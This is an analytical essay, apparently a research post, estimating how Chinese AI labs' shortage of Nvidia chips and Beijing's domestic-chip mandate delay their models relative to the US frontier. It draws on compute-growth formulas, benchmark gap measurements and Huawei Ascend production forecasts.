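Frontier training runs grow every year, so a firm with less computing power than it expected can only match a run from some time ago. Suppose that frontier training compute grows g-fold a year, and that the firm has a fraction f of the effective compute it would otherwise have had. Frontier runs were that much smaller L years ago, where g^L = 1/f. Solving for L gives

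L = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

Losing half the compute always sets a model back by one doubling time. If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so the delay L is ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5 years.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from four to six. Its 2024 estimate was four to five. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives about 3.5, based on a line through twelve models released since 2012. Fivefold is the better guide to the present because it leaves out the slower early years, but growth may not stay that fast. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and runs of much more than a year look unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would fall to about 3.4-fold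 a year.

The table gives the delay in months for several values of f and g.

| Compute left | 3.5-fold growth | Fourfold | Fivefold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 25% | 13.3 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 22.1 | 19.9 | 17.2 | 15.4 |

When the computing power used to train frontier models grows faster, losing the same share of it delays a model less, because frontier training runs were at the smaller size more recently. But models also improve more each month, so each month of delay means missing more improvement.

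At fivefold growth, replacing H200s with the same number of Ascend 910Cs would set a model back by between 1.7 and 7.7 months, using the best and worst utilisation in the earlier comparison. The national losses estimated in the previous section would cause shorter delays. Going without the H200s that Beijing held back would have delayed Chinese developers by between eleven days and five weeks while they could still rent chips abroad. Losing all the rented chips would delay them by about 2.7 months.

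Those are averages, and some firms are much more exposed. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China. A firm left with a quarter of its compute would fall about ten months behind. Moonshot's own forecast for losing its overseas computing was milder. At the low end, its six-month release interval would double, which corresponds to losing about 55% of its compute. Moonshot may therefore have expected to replace some of the rented chips.

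### Where the formula fails

The formula treats larger training runs as the only source of progress. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three sources: computing power, algorithms and data. It estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by two to six times a year. If a firm short of chips still gets all of these improvements, its delay is

L = ln(1/f) / ln(g × e)

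where e is the yearly gain in efficiency. With fivefold growth in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, losing half the compute costs only 3.1 months. Across the report's whole range for e, the delay is between 2.4 and 3.6 months.

A firm short of chips probably won't get all of these improvements, because researchers find them by running experiments. Most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). Suppose a firm has 100 units of compute and uses 30 for the final training run and 70 for experiments. If it loses half its compute but keeps the final run at full size, it has only 20 units left for experiments, a cut of 71%. The formula, applied to the final run, would show no delay, but the damage would appear in the next model, for which the firm would have tested far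 fewer ideas.

If progress depends on a firm's total computing power rather than the amount used in its largest training run, g should be the growth rate of that total. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles about every nine months. At that rate, losing half its computing power would set a firm back about nine months.

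Parekh reports that a researcher at a leading Chinese technology company said he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training altogether. If they left, the company would also lose experience that extra chips couldn't quickly replace.

Past models offer a rough test of the formula. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it calls that figure speculative. Under the formula, this sixteenfold difference implies a lag of about 20 months, but K2 Thinking scored about as well as the best American models from seven months earlier. Moonshot could learn from what others had already done, so a follower's real delay is probably shorter than the basic formula implies, at least while it can still copy the leaders.

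### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so the index can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the best American score was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, this gap averaged seven months. It was longest, at 14 months, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, and it never fell below four months.

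The US government's estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. It uses a similar method, in which the chance that a model solves a task depends on the model's capability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) fitted this formula to results from nine benchmarks for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, giving equal weight to five fields, including software engineering and mathematics. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which put V4-Pro eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. The benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report implied a gap of only two months.

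Private tests account for part of that disagreement. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, V4-Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private result is more convincing, because developers can tune a model for public tests or accidentally train it on the answers. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs America's export controls and has an interest in a wide gap, since that makes the controls look effective. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which limits how much that interest could have affected them.

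Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, averages benchmark scores using its own weights. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reports that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the firm's index. On that index, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier when it came out in July 2026. Using a preliminary ECI score, scaling01 put the gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months. K3 was excellent at coding but weak at advanced mathematics, where it did worse than a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2, so an index that gives more weight to coding will show a smaller gap for K3.

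All of these figures measure how long ago an American model was last as good as the Chinese one. scaling01 instead estimated how long Chinese developers will take to reach the current American level. Extending the ECI trend, scaling01 estimated that they would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, in about March 2027, 11 months later. This estimate is less certain because it assumes that Chinese progress continues at its recent pace, and because scaling01 had to convert Mythos Preview's score from Anthropic's own version of the index.

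The commentary on K3 varied just as much. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that America led by six to 12 months. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think-tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, was more pessimistic. A week after K3's launch he put China six to 18 months behind, mainly for lack of computing power, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*.

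In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3%, the smallest on record. A percentage can't be compared directly with a gap in months. When the best models score close to full marks, a three-point difference may represent many months of work on the hardest problems.

### Did the gap move after the mandates began?

The gap widened in the second half of 2025 and narrowed in 2026. The table lists the measurements by date. The last two rows cover only cybersecurity and compare models that anyone can download, most of them Chinese, with the best closed models.

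| Date | Measure | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 average | Epoch AI's index | Best at each date | 7 |
| December 2025 | Epoch AI's index | Best at that date | About 8 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 |
| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |
| July 2026 | Epoch AI's index, preliminary | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| July 2026 | UK government cyber tests | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 |
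| October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The British figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The two sources use different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't show that the gap had started to widen again.

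Model scores from late 2025 are consistent with the mandate having done harm, but they don't establish that it did. Alibaba's best models of July and September, Moonshot's of November and DeepSeek's of December all scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, while the best American score rose from 150 to 154 over roughly the same period. DeepSeek had lost months to its failed Ascend run, which may help explain its score. But nobody has reported that Alibaba or Moonshot tried to train those models on domestic chips, and their scores were flat too. Each score also has a margin of error of about three points, so some improvement could have gone undetected.

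The narrowing of the gap in 2026 doesn't prove that the mandate is harmless either. K3 did more than any other model to close the gap, and Nvidia chips outside China played a vital role in training it, according to Parekh. When the leading Chinese model comes from a firm that avoided domestic chips, the national gap doesn't measure how much those chips slow down the firms that use them. The gap might also have closed further if Beijing had let developers have more H200s in China.

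American models also contributed to Chinese progress. In October 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) carried a Reuters report that new models from DeepSeek and Moonshot had benefited from distilling Astra. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, including through distillation and smuggled chips. A chip shortage could slow the homegrown part while distillation speeds up the other, leaving the measured gap unchanged.

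The gap also depends on when American companies release their models. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. scaling01 argues that in mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty. If so, slower American releases, not Chinese chips, account for part of the narrowing.

### Where the nine-month figure comes from

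*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Its headline listed export controls, still-maturing chip software and the American crackdown on distillation as causes. The figure appears to be the October estimate by DeepSeek's researchers, which Parekh attributes to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

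Their nine-month estimate was for the total gap if they lost distillation completely, so it doesn't measure the effect of domestic chips. They made it before Washington restricted rented computing, and losing rented chips could widen the gap. By the formula, the three to six extra months are equivalent to losing between a third and 55% of a firm's compute. But nobody has measured the extra months, and the people who made the estimate worked for a company that reportedly relied on distillation.

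### Can better designs make up for missing chips?

Firms with few chips have a strong reason to design models that need less computing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that MiniMax redesigned its model to save memory, and that Z.AI says the new design of GLM-5.4 lets its 750 billion parameters match the performance of models with two to three trillion. Those models would be 2.7 to four times as large as GLM-5.4. If training compute fell in proportion to size, the saving would equal seven to ten months of growth in frontier training compute.

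Training compute probably didn't fall that much, because it depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token, and a design can have fewer parameters in total without using fewer per token. Z.AI is also still developing the larger GLM-5.5, so it presumably expects a larger model to bring further gains even with better designs.

The evidence from outside the companies is mixed. CAISI found that V4-Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison uses developers' prices, which may not reflect how much computing each model uses. scaling01 judged that K3 still reasoned less efficiently than American models.

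When an efficient design works, firms with more chips can adopt it too. If a new method halves the compute that every developer needs, a lab with five times as many chips as its rival can still do five times as much training. The inventor has an advantage only until its rivals copy the method. Chinese labs often publish their models and describe how they built them, which makes copying easier. The leading American labs publish much less, so Chinese firms have to rediscover many of the American labs' improvements.

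Some savings are harder to cancel out in this way. A model that needs little high-bandwidth memory is more useful to a Chinese firm that can't get enough of it than to an American firm that can, so the benefit may last even after everyone knows the design. Efficiency can make up for part of a chip shortage, but mainly where it relieves a limit that rivals don't have.

### The world frontier and open-weight models

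A slowdown in China does not directly slow the world frontier, because American labs set it. Every model that topped Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. About 70% of the world's AI computing power is American and 10% is Chinese, according to an estimate in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). American developers also continue to expand quickly. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year.

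There could still be indirect effects, in different directions. American labs would have fewer published Chinese methods to borrow and might feel less pressure to release models quickly. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones, and a Chinese slowdown would ease that pressure. But chips that Chinese firms can't use also become available to others. The Business Times reports that in November data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the cost of renting a B300 had fallen by 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. The fall is small and more likely due to the new American rule than to anything Beijing did.

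The effect on open-weight models would be much larger. Anyone can download and run these models because their developers publish the parameters, and the best ones are mostly Chinese. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that between January and May 2026 the best open models were on average four months, or eight points, behind the closed frontier. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and seven points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take almost seven months. The same data can suggest a lag of four or seven months, depending on how one converts points into time.

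If Chinese labs slow down by several months, the open-weight frontier will probably slow by nearly as much unless developers elsewhere fill the gap. In August 2025, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored about six points below Alibaba's best open model, or roughly five months of progress at the average pace. Companies that run their own copies of Chinese models would have to wait longer for better ones or pay for closed models. These include American businesses, since Z.AI and Moonshot have supplied open models to US customers, according to EconoTimes.

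A slower open-weight frontier would also delay the spread of dangerous abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. K3's safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. A company can't recall copies of an open model the way it can restrict or withdraw a closed one, so a few months' delay would give defenders that much longer to prepare.

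## How long would a slowdown last?

Moving software to a new chip and training engineers to use it should slow a firm for a year or two at most. A chip shortage can set a firm further back every year until factories meet demand. China's shortage will probably last until at least 2028 and could continue past 2030. Tencent and Alibaba expect conditions to improve in 2027 or 2028, while most outside forecasts of Chinese chip production imply a longer shortage. But some of those forecasters have underestimated Huawei before.

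### One-time costs and continuing shortages

Suppose a lab loses three months rewriting kernels and repairing its cluster, then works as fast as it would have on Nvidia chips. Its next model comes out three months late, and so does the one after that, but the delay doesn't grow. The lab may recover some of those three months by copying what its rivals publish.

Labs have to repeat some of the software work for each new chip, and Huawei plans a new Ascend generation about once a year. According to Epoch AI, the 950 can run programs written in the style CUDA uses, while earlier Ascends required a style that was harder to program in. Code written for Nvidia should therefore be easier to move to the 950, but a lab that spent 2025 tuning kernels for the 910C may have to redo some of them. Each generation should still take less work than the last as engineers gain experience.

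A shortage can keep adding delay. Suppose that the computing power behind frontier models grows g-fold a year, and that a firm starts with a fraction f of it and grows h-fold a year. After t years, the firm has as much as the frontier had L years earlier:

f × h^t = g^(t − L)

Solving for L gives

L = ln(1/f) / ln(g) + t × (1 − ln(h)/ln(g))

The first term is the lag from the previous section. The second lengthens that lag by 1 − ln(h)/ln(g) years each year. If the firm's compute grows threefold a year and the frontier's fourfold, this is 0.21 years, or about two and a half months. At that rate, the shortage adds three months of delay in 14 months, as much as the software problem did, and more than a year in five years.

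The table shows how many months the lag grows each year. A negative number means that the firm is catching up.

| Growth of the firm's compute | Frontier grows 3.5-fold | Fourfold | Fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Threefold | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Fourfold | −1.3 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Fivefold | −3.4 | −1.9 | 0 |

A firm with fewer chips than its rivals can stop falling further behind if its computing power grows as fast as theirs. Better algorithms and copying probably make the real lag smaller than the formula implies.

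### DeepSeek tries again

DeepSeek's next flagship, V5, should show whether the software problems of 2025 were temporary. The company plans to train it on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), which cites a Chinese financial newspaper and its industry sources. Pre-training on the Ascend 950DT could begin as early as the end of 2026, according to Dolphin Research's investor analysis *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), which cites The Information.

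The plan may still change. In September, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek wanted its 160,000 950DTs for running models and that leading Chinese labs still trained largely on Nvidia chips (The Straits Times, 2026, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*). Dolphin Research concludes from the conflicting reports that pre-training on Ascend chips is only an intended direction for now.

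Large clusters could cause trouble again. In DeepSeek's own tests, chips combined the results from a model's experts at 347 GB a second when the experts were spread over eight chips, but at only 278 GB a second when they were spread over 128. Huawei reportedly claims that a cluster of 1,000 chips runs for 300 hours between failures, so one with 16,000 would stop about every 19 hours. That is one failure per 300,000 chip-hours, about one-sixth of the rate Meta had with H100s when it trained Llama 3. A young platform is unlikely to be so much more reliable than a mature one, so Huawei may be counting fewer kinds of failure.

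Dolphin Research expects delivery of the 160,000 chips to take 18 months, and thinks the full results won't be clear until 2028. But DeepSeek could train V5 before it has them all. If V5 takes five times as much computation as V4-Pro, 40,000 950DTs could finish the run in about 40 days at 40% utilisation, or 80 days at 20%. If Huawei starts delivering at the end of 2026 and keeps a steady pace, DeepSeek will have 40,000 of them by mid-2027. V5 could then come out in the second half of 2027 if the first long run works. Another failure like the one in 2025 would probably delay the release until 2028.

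Shan and Patel forecast that DeepSeek would rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027, partly because Huawei has no frontier lab to prove its chips and DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power. They also mention pressure to build a fully Chinese system. The switch they forecast could come well before DeepSeek stops losing time, since a lab that can't get better chips may use mostly Huawei's.

Even 160,000 chips would increase DeepSeek's computing power more slowly than one might expect. Together they have the 16-bit speed of about 80,000 H100s. The Nvidia chips DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025 were equivalent to about 25,000 H100s, because most were weak H20s. If the order is complete by mid-2028, DeepSeek's computing power will have grown only about 1.6-fold a year since early 2025. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at those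 rates DeepSeek would fall about six months further behind every year. This calculation leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and other orders, so DeepSeek's real growth is probably faster.

### When the companies expect relief

Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the 960DT, the version for training, will arrive three quarters earlier than Huawei had planned. The Ascend 970 should follow in 2028, and Huawei says each generation will have twice the computing power of the one before.

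To keep up, a developer needs more chips each year as well as faster ones. If frontier training compute grows four- or fivefold a year and each new Ascend is twice as fast, the developer has to buy two to two and a half times as many chips as the year before. Launch dates can also be misleading, because customers may wait months for large deliveries. Dolphin Research reports that systems using the 950DT were still in testing in October 2026, and Huawei expected to supply them in volume only around the end of the year. The 960DT could therefore launch just as most customers are getting its predecessor.

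Ganglani reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, predicted a sharp increase in production of the company's T-Head chips in 2027 or 2028. Wu said this would put Alibaba "in a better position to control and pace" the development of its models, which suggests that chip supply is limiting that pace now. He also expected cloud revenue growth to recover by 2028.

Wu's date is plausible if Chinese memory production grows as expected. Epoch AI assumes that the memory maker CXMT will start 100,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2028, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026. It also assumes Huawei's share of this memory will fall from 75% to 65%. That would leave 35,000 wafers a month for Alibaba, Cambricon and others, up from 7,500.

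Tencent's president, Martin Lau, was less precise, saying that American controls would "speed up" China's domestic chip industry and that all Chinese companies would eventually have to rely on it. He expected equipment prices to stay high in 2027 and fall substantially in 2028, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Lau also said computing efficiency was doubling every year. That will help Tencent train better models but won't reduce the company's lag if rivals improve just as quickly.

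Both men were speaking to investors and had reasons to call the trouble temporary, Wu because of T-Head's planned listing and Lau because Tencent had just reported a 527% rise in capital spending. Neither company said when its models would stop being late. Tencent's strongest evidence of progress was in inference, where its domestic chips were generating far more tokens than it had expected a year earlier.

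### Why the shortage could outlast 2028

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. China probably won't make its own advanced lithography machines before the end of the decade, and without them SMIC fits only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area.

Huawei's roadmap depends heavily on packaging. Huawei promises that the 970 will be four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's next process will add only about 20% more transistors per square millimetre. Most of the gain will have to come from larger dies or putting more dies in one package. Larger dies would lower SMIC's yield, and one packaging fault can ruin several good dies and their memory. Even if Huawei succeeds, it won't have a chip close to Nvidia's B200 until the 970, four years after the B200's release.

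Nvidia's chips will also have improved by then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in peak speed per chip to grow from about sevenfold to 17.5-fold in 2027. These figures are for four-bit arithmetic, so they exaggerate the difference for training, which mostly uses 8 or 16 bits. They may also leave out Huawei's decision to bring the 960DT forward. But Nvidia is improving its memory quickly too. Its new Rubin chip has a memory bandwidth of 22 TB a second, compared with 14.4 TB planned for Huawei's 970.

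By 2028, Nvidia could be making chips equivalent to almost 100 million H100s a year. Huawei could make the equivalent of about one million if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, up from 880,000 in 2026. Nvidia's output would have grown about 2.1-fold a year over that period, and Huawei's about 7% a year. At those rates, Huawei would fall another 11 months behind Nvidia in output every year. A developer's lag would change more slowly because developers can keep using the chips they already have.

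Huawei is growing slowly even though Chinese memory production is rising rapidly. Its production of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory should grow from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to about a million in 2028, which is faster growth than Nvidia's. But Huawei will probably use up its stockpile of foreign memory over the same period, which cancels out much of the gain. The shortage will therefore probably be most severe in 2027 and 2028.

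After that, Huawei could start to catch up. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese factories make 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. Huawei's output would have grown at least 3.5-fold a year since 2028, but it would still be about a seventh of Nvidia's output in 2028.

The increase may already be running late. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume in late November 2026. Huawei was shipping chips with own-brand memory but hadn't said who made the memory. Epoch AI's estimates assume that Chinese suppliers would provide enough memory for 240,000 Ascends in 2026, so even a few months' delay could reduce the number of chips Huawei finishes in 2027.

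Huawei also hopes to stack layers of processor circuits, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. It calls the technique LogicFolding and is trying it in phones first, because their chips are small and produce little heat. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is likely to start stacking denser circuits.

Chinese developers could also lose some of the Nvidia chips they now get illegally. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about two kilowatts per chip in a Blackwell system, that would be 750,000 Blackwells. The estimate is based partly on trade statistics that also cover ordinary servers, and Bloomberg describes the smuggling as modest. If the estimate is right, stricter enforcement would make the shortage much worse.

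### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of Chinese chip production have been wrong in both directions. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it got more foreign memory. They expected Chinese memory to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. That same month, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 (RCR Wireless, *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*) and 100,000 of a new four-die chip (Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). Cambricon, a smaller rival, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*).

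| What was forecast | Forecast or target | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ascends made in 2025 | 805,000 (Patel and colleagues) | 800,000 |
| Ascends made in 2026 | Under 1 million without more foreign memory (Patel and colleagues) | 1.5 million |
| Ascends made in 2026 | 700,000 (Huawei's plan) | 1.5 million |
| Ascends with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, 2026 | 250,000–300,000 (Patel and colleagues) | 240,000 |
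| Cambricon chips made in 2026 | 500,000 (company target) | About 100,000 shipped in the first half |

The later figures for Huawei are Epoch AI's estimates, and the one for Cambricon comes from IDC's market shares. Patel and colleagues were almost exactly right about 2025, though they made that forecast two-thirds of the way through the year. They were also close on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. They were wrong about 2026 because they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei used it in half of its chips and still had foreign memory for many of the others.

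The 1.5 million figure is a forecast and may be too high. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. If Huawei ships the same number in the second half, its total for the year will be about 1.1 million, still well above its reported plan. But Cambricon would have to ship four times as many chips in the second half as in the first to meet its target.

Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 could also be too low, because it too assumes that Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei made another 750,000 chips that year with slower memory, each as fast as an H100, its output would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 1.75 million, which is still less than 2% of Nvidia's. China would therefore face a severe shortage even if the forecast were much too low.

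### Does a delay now buy independence later?

Beijing could accept these delays and still defend its mandate with the infant-industry argument. Alexander Hamilton and Friedrich List used it in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries to justify protecting new industries from established foreign competitors. They argued that a country might have to put up with worse or more expensive goods while its own producers learned.

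Applied to AI chips, the argument is that a new platform has many faults that engineers find only by using it. The first lab to train on the platform loses months finding them, and its competitors then benefit from the repaired software. Each lab therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first, and the chip improves slowly. A government can end the wait by making several labs use the chip. Their orders pay for factories and new designs, and their complaints help the chipmaker improve its software. Eventually the labs choose the chip without being told to, and a foreign government can no longer stop their work by cutting off supplies.

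A simple condition shows when this is worth the lost time:

d < p × s

Here d is the number of months a lab loses now, p is the chance that a foreign government later cuts off its chips, and s is the number of months its earlier experience would then save. If the attempt to train on Ascends delayed DeepSeek by four months and the chance of a cut-off was 50%, the experience would have to save more than eight months. Now that Washington has restricted rented chips as well, p is much closer to 1, so a saving of just over four months might be enough. But nobody has measured s, and the condition leaves out the value a government places on independence itself.

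The economists John Stuart Mill and Charles Bastable set stricter tests. A protected industry must eventually survive without protection, and its later benefits must be worth more than the protection cost. Chinese chips can meet these tests only if they improve through use and Nvidia doesn't improve so quickly that they never become competitive.

Using the chips helps improve their software. Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's software advantage to frontier labs that push its chips to their limits and expose weaknesses, and thinks Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei. DeepSeek reportedly already influences the design of Huawei's future chips (Hess, 2026, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*). But Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, so Huawei is learning less from those labs than it could.

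How much Huawei learns also depends on what buyers use its chips for. A bank that uses Ascends to answer customers' questions won't show Huawei what goes wrong when 10,000 of the chips train a model together. When Chinese officials reserved H200s for training in July 2026, they protected model development from delays, but they also gave Huawei less of the training experience it most needed.

Manufacturing improves less from use. Large orders help SMIC and CXMT pay for factories and give them practice, which should raise yields. But foreign governments won't let SMIC buy some lithography machines, and more training on Ascends won't change that. Nvidia's lead in hardware is likely to keep growing for at least two more years, so Huawei probably can't pass the test this decade if it has to match Nvidia.

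China could still become independent with weaker chips if it has enough of them. Meituan has shown that domestic chips can train a model as large as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If China became independent this way, the mandate would protect Chinese developers from a complete cut-off but would not bring them level with the American labs.

A stronger objection is that Huawei didn't need Beijing to create demand for its chips. Washington had already barred the best Nvidia products, and AsiaOne notes that export controls helped Huawei become a major supplier. In 2025 Huawei was so short of chips that Cambricon and others were filling the gap, Gulf News reports. By September 2026 Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times.

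When Huawei sells every chip it can make, a mandate can't increase the total number in use. It mainly affects which companies get the chips, what they pay and whether they use them for training. Officials may have helped Huawei learn by steering DeepSeek towards training on Ascend chips in 2025, but Huawei probably learned very little from officials pressing ordinary companies to order chips too.

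Beijing's best reply is that Washington could change its mind, as it did over the H20 and the H200. Chip and memory factories take years to build, and investors will spend less on them if they fear Nvidia might return to China and take their customers. Beijing makes those investments safer by keeping Nvidia out even when Washington would allow it to sell there.

But Beijing could reassure investors without making any lab train on Ascends before the chips are ready. It could guarantee future purchases or announce a quota that takes effect in 2028. Washington's new rule also makes a return to the old market less likely, and Nanos and colleagues expect Congress to add more restrictions. Chinese chipmakers have less need for a mandate to protect them from Nvidia if the American controls look likely to last.
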